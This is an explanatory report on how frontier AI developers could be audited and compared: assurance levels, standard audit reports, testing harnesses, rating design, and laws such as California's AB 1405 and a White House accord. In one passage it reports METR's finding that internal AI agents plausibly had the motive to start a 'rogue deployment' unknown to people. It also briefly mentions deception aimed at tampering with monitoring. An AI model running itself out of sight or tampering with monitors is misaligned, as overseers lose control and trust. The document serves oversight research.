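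Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Auditors could ask different questions at each company, but every report would state a level, so readers would know how confident the auditor is in the conclusions.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, from the outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
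| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inside of key models, test logs, records of decisions, staff from several teams | Problems in whatever it didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
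| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also computing hardware and facilities, at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says. At AAL-2, it reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it is auditing is the one customers use, but it still assumes nobody is actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor could examine anything and would catch most corner-cutting. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy readers who expect the company to cheat, such as a government checking that a rival is keeping to a treaty.

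In January 2026, the paper estimated that AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. It estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. It recommends at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. At the paper's prices, auditing all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index at AAL-2 would cost at least $9 million.

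A level measures how confident readers can be in an audit's findings, not how safe the company is. Suppose auditors examine the two invented companies, Kestrel and Linnet, at AAL-2 and find that Kestrel ran every test its policy requires before a release, while Linnet skipped two. Readers can trust both findings equally because the auditors checked both companies equally hard, but the finding about Linnet is bad news. In principle, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

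The label "AAL-2" would be easy to misunderstand because it looks like a score, and a company could advertise it as one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits at a specified level before they buy AI for areas such as health and defence. Those governments would also need to require a satisfactory audit result.

Even the claim that two companies have been checked equally hard is only approximate, because the levels combine depth with breadth. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic, for example, was close to AAL-2 in depth but covered only research speed. An audit of fixed length also examines a smaller share of a company that runs dozens of models than of one that runs two. An auditor could correctly find that the public flagship is well controlled and never look at a riskier model the company uses internally. The paper describes its levels as preliminary sketches, and they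 would need tighter definitions before a law or contract could rely on them.

### A fixed procedure and report

The same paper proposes that every audit follow the same steps, from agreeing the scope and access, through gathering and verifying evidence, to reporting. Every report would have the same sections, covering the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the auditor's recommendations. Each report would also list anything the auditor left out and explain why. Auditors would still choose their own methods, ideally recording their choices before they see any results.

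This makes the coverage of audits comparable. A reader comparing two reports could see that one auditor checked whether outsiders could steal the company's models and the other didn't, or that one company refused to hand over its incident logs. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions from a refusal that the company can't justify, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could improve its report by withholding unfavourable evidence.

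The findings themselves remain hard to compare. If one auditor spends three days trying to get past a company's filters and another spends three weeks, "no serious failures found" means something different in each report. The paper calls for consistent methods, which are meant to let readers compare companies' results, but it also calls for auditors to be free to choose their methods, and these aims conflict.

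A second auditor could show how much this matters by repeating part of an audit with the same access. The more often auditors agree about the same company, the more likely it is that a difference between their conclusions about two companies reflects the companies rather than the auditors. The paper suggests that funders pay for public reports on audit quality, and lists this kind of agreement as one thing to measure.

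The AI Evaluator Forum already recommends a modest disclosure standard, AEF-1. It covers who carried out an evaluation, its scope, and any limits the company placed on access and publication. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. An assessor can meet the standard without changing any tests, so it should be easier to adopt than shared methods.

### One exercise at several companies

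One assessor can also examine several companies at about the same time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes such an exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR got access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. It studied what the models could do, whether they behaved as intended and how well the companies monitored them.

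METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. A rater working from public documents couldn't have reached that conclusion with much confidence, because it concerns models the public hasn't seen.

Having one assessor removes the differences between assessors, although the companies may still have given METR unequal access. According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the project, each company received a private report and the public received one industry-wide report of more than 300 pages. Readers therefore can't use the findings in the private reports to rank the companies.

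The private reports may well have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, since none had to risk coming last in public. But they make the exercise less useful to a customer or legislator, and a finding about the industry as a whole puts little pressure on any one company. METR could keep the detailed reports private but publish each company's answers to a few shared questions, such as what share of its internal agents' activity it monitors.

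### Two scores for one model

For model tests, a tester can publish one score from a standard harness and another from the company's own, as ARC Prize now plans to do. Suppose a tester runs Kestrel's and Linnet's models on a test of hacking skills:

| | Standard harness | Company's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 40% | 70% |
| Linnet | 45% | 50% |

Linnet's model is slightly better under equal conditions, so it ranks first on the standard harness. But Kestrel's model is more capable at its best, and its safeguards should be strong enough for a model that scores 70%. Decisions about safeguards should be based on the higher of a model's two scores.

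The scores in the right-hand column are harder to compare with each other. Linnet's model may have little hidden ability, or Linnet may have put little work into its harness. Linnet has a reason not to try very hard on a test of dangerous skills, so a low score from the company's own harness needs some evidence that the company tried.

One remedy is to standardise the effort instead of the set-up. An independent tester could spend the same number of hours and the same computing budget trying to raise each model's score, using whatever tools suit the model, and then publish the budget with the result. The test would still favour models that are easy to work with, but a company could no longer get a lower score by stopping early.

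Because Linnet's weights are open, anyone can retrain its model or build a better harness for it. A tester should therefore also include some retraining in the second score, and treat the result as a minimum for what others will eventually manage. Kestrel's score can go out of date too, but Kestrel can tighten its filters if someone finds a better way to use its model for hacking.

### A common core with modules

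A company rating can combine questions that apply to every developer with a module that depends on how the developer releases its models. The shared questions might cover the safety framework, tests for dangerous capabilities, security before release, and governance. A module for hosted models would measure how often attackers get past the filters and how quickly the company responds. A module for open-weight models would assess how much harm someone could do with a copy after removing its safeguards.

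Both modules should address the same harm, here serious misuse after release, and marks should depend on how much of the risk remains. If marks depended on the number of precautions, the company with the longer module could score higher without being any safer. The rater should assign modules according to what a company offers. Mistral, which publishes model weights and also sells access to models it hosts, would have to complete both.

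A company that doesn't meet a criterion would have to explain why and show how it prevents the harm in some other way. Similarly, companies listed on the London Stock Exchange have had to follow a code of corporate governance or explain where they depart from it since the 1990s. The weakness is that a company can repeat the same vague explanation year after year. A rater could discourage this by publishing whether it accepts each explanation and counting the criterion as unmet when it rejects one.

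Under this design, core scores are comparable across all companies, and module scores are comparable across companies that release their models in the same way. Comparing a hosted module with an open-weight one takes more judgement, because the rater has to decide which scores represent about the same remaining risk in each. No one can measure that precisely, so the rater should publish its reasons.

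Here is how Kestrel and Linnet might do, with each row marked out of 100 and every row counting equally:

| | Kestrel | Linnet |
|---|---|---|
| Core: safety framework | 70 | 60 |
| Core: tests for dangerous capabilities | 60 | 80 |
| Core: security before release | 70 | 50 |
| Core: governance and whistleblowing | 40 | 70 |
| Module: misuse after release | 80 (hosted) | 40 (open-weight) |
| **Average** | **64** | **60** |
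| **Single grade** | **C** | **C** |
| Level of audit | AAL-2 | AAL-1 |

Kestrel scored 80 on its module because outside testers rarely got past its filters, and the company fixed each gap within days. Linnet explained that it couldn't monitor or withdraw its model, so it had removed hazardous material from the training data instead. The rater accepted this as a relevant substitute. But outside specialists then restored some of the missing knowledge by retraining a copy of the model, so Linnet scored only 40.

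If a C covers scores from 60 to 69, both companies get the same grade, even though Kestrel's staff would struggle to raise a concern safely, while Linnet's problem is that a skilled attacker could misuse its model. Someone with job offers from both companies might care most about the governance row. A legislator worried about biological weapons would look at the module and at the tests for dangerous capabilities.

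How the rater treats that one module also determines which developer ranks first. With its own module, Linnet averages 60, behind Kestrel's 64. If the rater used only the hosted questions and gave Linnet zero, its average would fall to 52. If the rater excused Linnet from those questions, its average over the remaining four rows would be 65, one point above Kestrel's. A reader who disagrees with the rater's approach can see its effect in the full profile, but not in the two Cs.

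The level of audit matters too. Linnet had only an AAL-1 audit, so its marks for security and governance rely more on what it reported about itself than Kestrel's do. The retraining result is an exception, because other specialists can download the model and repeat the test. Kestrel's filter results are harder to check, because Kestrel controls what outsiders can try and may block their accounts.

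A rater could still publish a grade for readers who want one, as long as the profile appears next to it. Readers would see from the grade that the two companies are roughly level under the rater's weights, and each company would still be able to see what to fix from the profile.

### How company accounts are audited

Financial reporting has combined common rules with tailored checks for decades. Accounting rules define terms such as revenue and debt for every listed company. Auditors then plan their work around each business. They might count the stock in a sample of a supermarket chain's shops, or look at when a software company records the income from a three-year contract.

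In the United States, a third body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), checks the auditors. Congress created it after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It sets standards for audits of listed companies, inspects the auditors' work and can punish bad auditing.

Investors can compare two companies' profits mainly because both follow the same accounting rules. Audits give investors a reason to believe the figures. A clean audit doesn't mean that a company is well run or a good investment, just as a high AAL doesn't mean that a developer is safe.

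Auditors have started to assess AI developers, but Brundage and colleagues note that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists for auditing frontier AI. An auditor can still check a developer against its own safety framework, but that is like checking a company's accounts against accounting rules the company wrote. Such an audit can show whether the developer kept its commitments, but not whether it is safer than a competitor that made different ones.

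The comparison with accounting has limits. Accountants can express almost everything in money, whereas no common unit covers both the theft of a model and help with a biological weapon. Accountants also have conventions for how large an error must be to matter, while AI auditors haven't agreed how much a model has to change before an earlier conclusion no longer holds. And a company can change its model's filters or tools far more often than it publishes accounts.

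Financial auditing's independence rules will also be harder to copy. Financial auditors face restrictions when a single client provides more than about 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. To stay under the limit, it would need other kinds of work, or someone other than the developers would have to pay for the audits.

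Enron committed fraud despite having accounting rules and an auditor, which is a good reason to have someone check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors. It would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its board would include many people from outside both AI and auditing, and ideally several governments would share the power to appoint its members, so that no single government could capture it.

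This body could inspect auditors, but it would still need criteria for assessing the companies. Without such criteria, it could confirm that two audits were thorough, but readers could not compare the results.

### What the law has chosen

Most AI safety laws so far require every large developer to have a policy, and leave much of its content to the company.

| | Same for every company covered | Decided by each company | What an auditor measures against |
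|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Duty to publish and follow a framework on listed topics | Thresholds and safeguards | No audit required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, from 1 January 2027 | Thresholds and safeguards | No audit required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Much of its safety policy | Probably its own policy, for the most part |
| EU Code of Practice | Main risks to assess, and required contents of frameworks and model reports | Risk levels, and which of them it will accept | The Code, with the EU's AI Office judging compliance |
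| White House accord | Four layers of control | The controls, tests and choice of auditor | Whether the controls work as intended |

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain serious incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But on the main risks, the framework only has to describe the company's approach. A strict company and a lax one can both comply if they describe their approach and then follow it. Brundage and colleagues find few substantive standards in existing regulation generally, and they call the choice of standards for auditors a key question for any law that requires audits.

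Illinois will therefore be an important test. Annual audits give every company the same deadline and make it harder to break a promise quietly. But if auditors mainly check whether each company follows its own policies, companies that promise less will pass more easily. Companies would then have a reason to weaken their frameworks before 2028. A legal minimum for the content of frameworks would reduce that incentive.

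The EU's Code of Practice is the most demanding of the five on content. Its signatories must all assess the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable risk levels and say which they would accept. A regulator can check that two companies assessed the same risks, but one company's second risk level may not match another's. Signing is voluntary, although developers that don't sign must still meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

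One proposal that goes further, which Brundage and colleagues mention without endorsing, is for governments to set a maximum level of risk in certain areas and for private bodies to work out how companies could stay below it. Kestrel might rely on its filters and Linnet on its training data, but both would have to meet the same limit. This is a good way to combine a common goal with different methods, but nobody can yet estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe accurately enough to tell a company just below the limit from one just above it.

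### Regulating the auditors

California has started by regulating auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises a law, signed in September 2026, that creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that companies need in order to comply with state law. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the state to open the registry in 2027.

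The law standardises auditors and their reports more than the questions auditors ask. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) lists what each report must contain, including the audit's scope, results and limitations, steps to fix any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must also sign each report. Every report will therefore contain the same kinds of information, but each company will have written part of the standard that its auditor applies.

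AB 1405 also has rules on independence. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign someone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the company within the past year. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job at a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version weakens this significantly by removing the cooling-off period, and only stops auditors from seeking or accepting a job at the company during the audit.

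A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, SB 813 makes an audit relevant to the case but not conclusive. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat it as a mitigating factor, which would give developers a reason to pay for one.

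SB 813 also directs the state to avoid duplicate work by accepting audits done under substantially similar requirements, once someone has checked for gaps. This will save companies money, but it could make their results harder to compare if one company relies on an international standard and another on an American one.

Newsom's order may lead to stronger rules. It called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether independent organisations should verify frontier developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and whether those organisations should work inside the companies. Such verification would be most useful for comparing developers if it covered both whether a framework is good enough and whether the company follows it.

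### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Each company would have four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

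The layers give the companies a common structure, and the board committee could be valuable because it gives the companies a body to receive outside findings. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

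The wording of the audit commitment also limits what readers can compare. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment, which has outside auditors assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". Each company decides what it intends, so if Kestrel wants its filters to block 99% of dangerous requests and another company aims for 80%, an auditor could give each a clean report for meeting its own target.

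The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce some of the shared rules that AI auditors lack, but the companies would be writing the rules for their own audits, and neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer signed. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.
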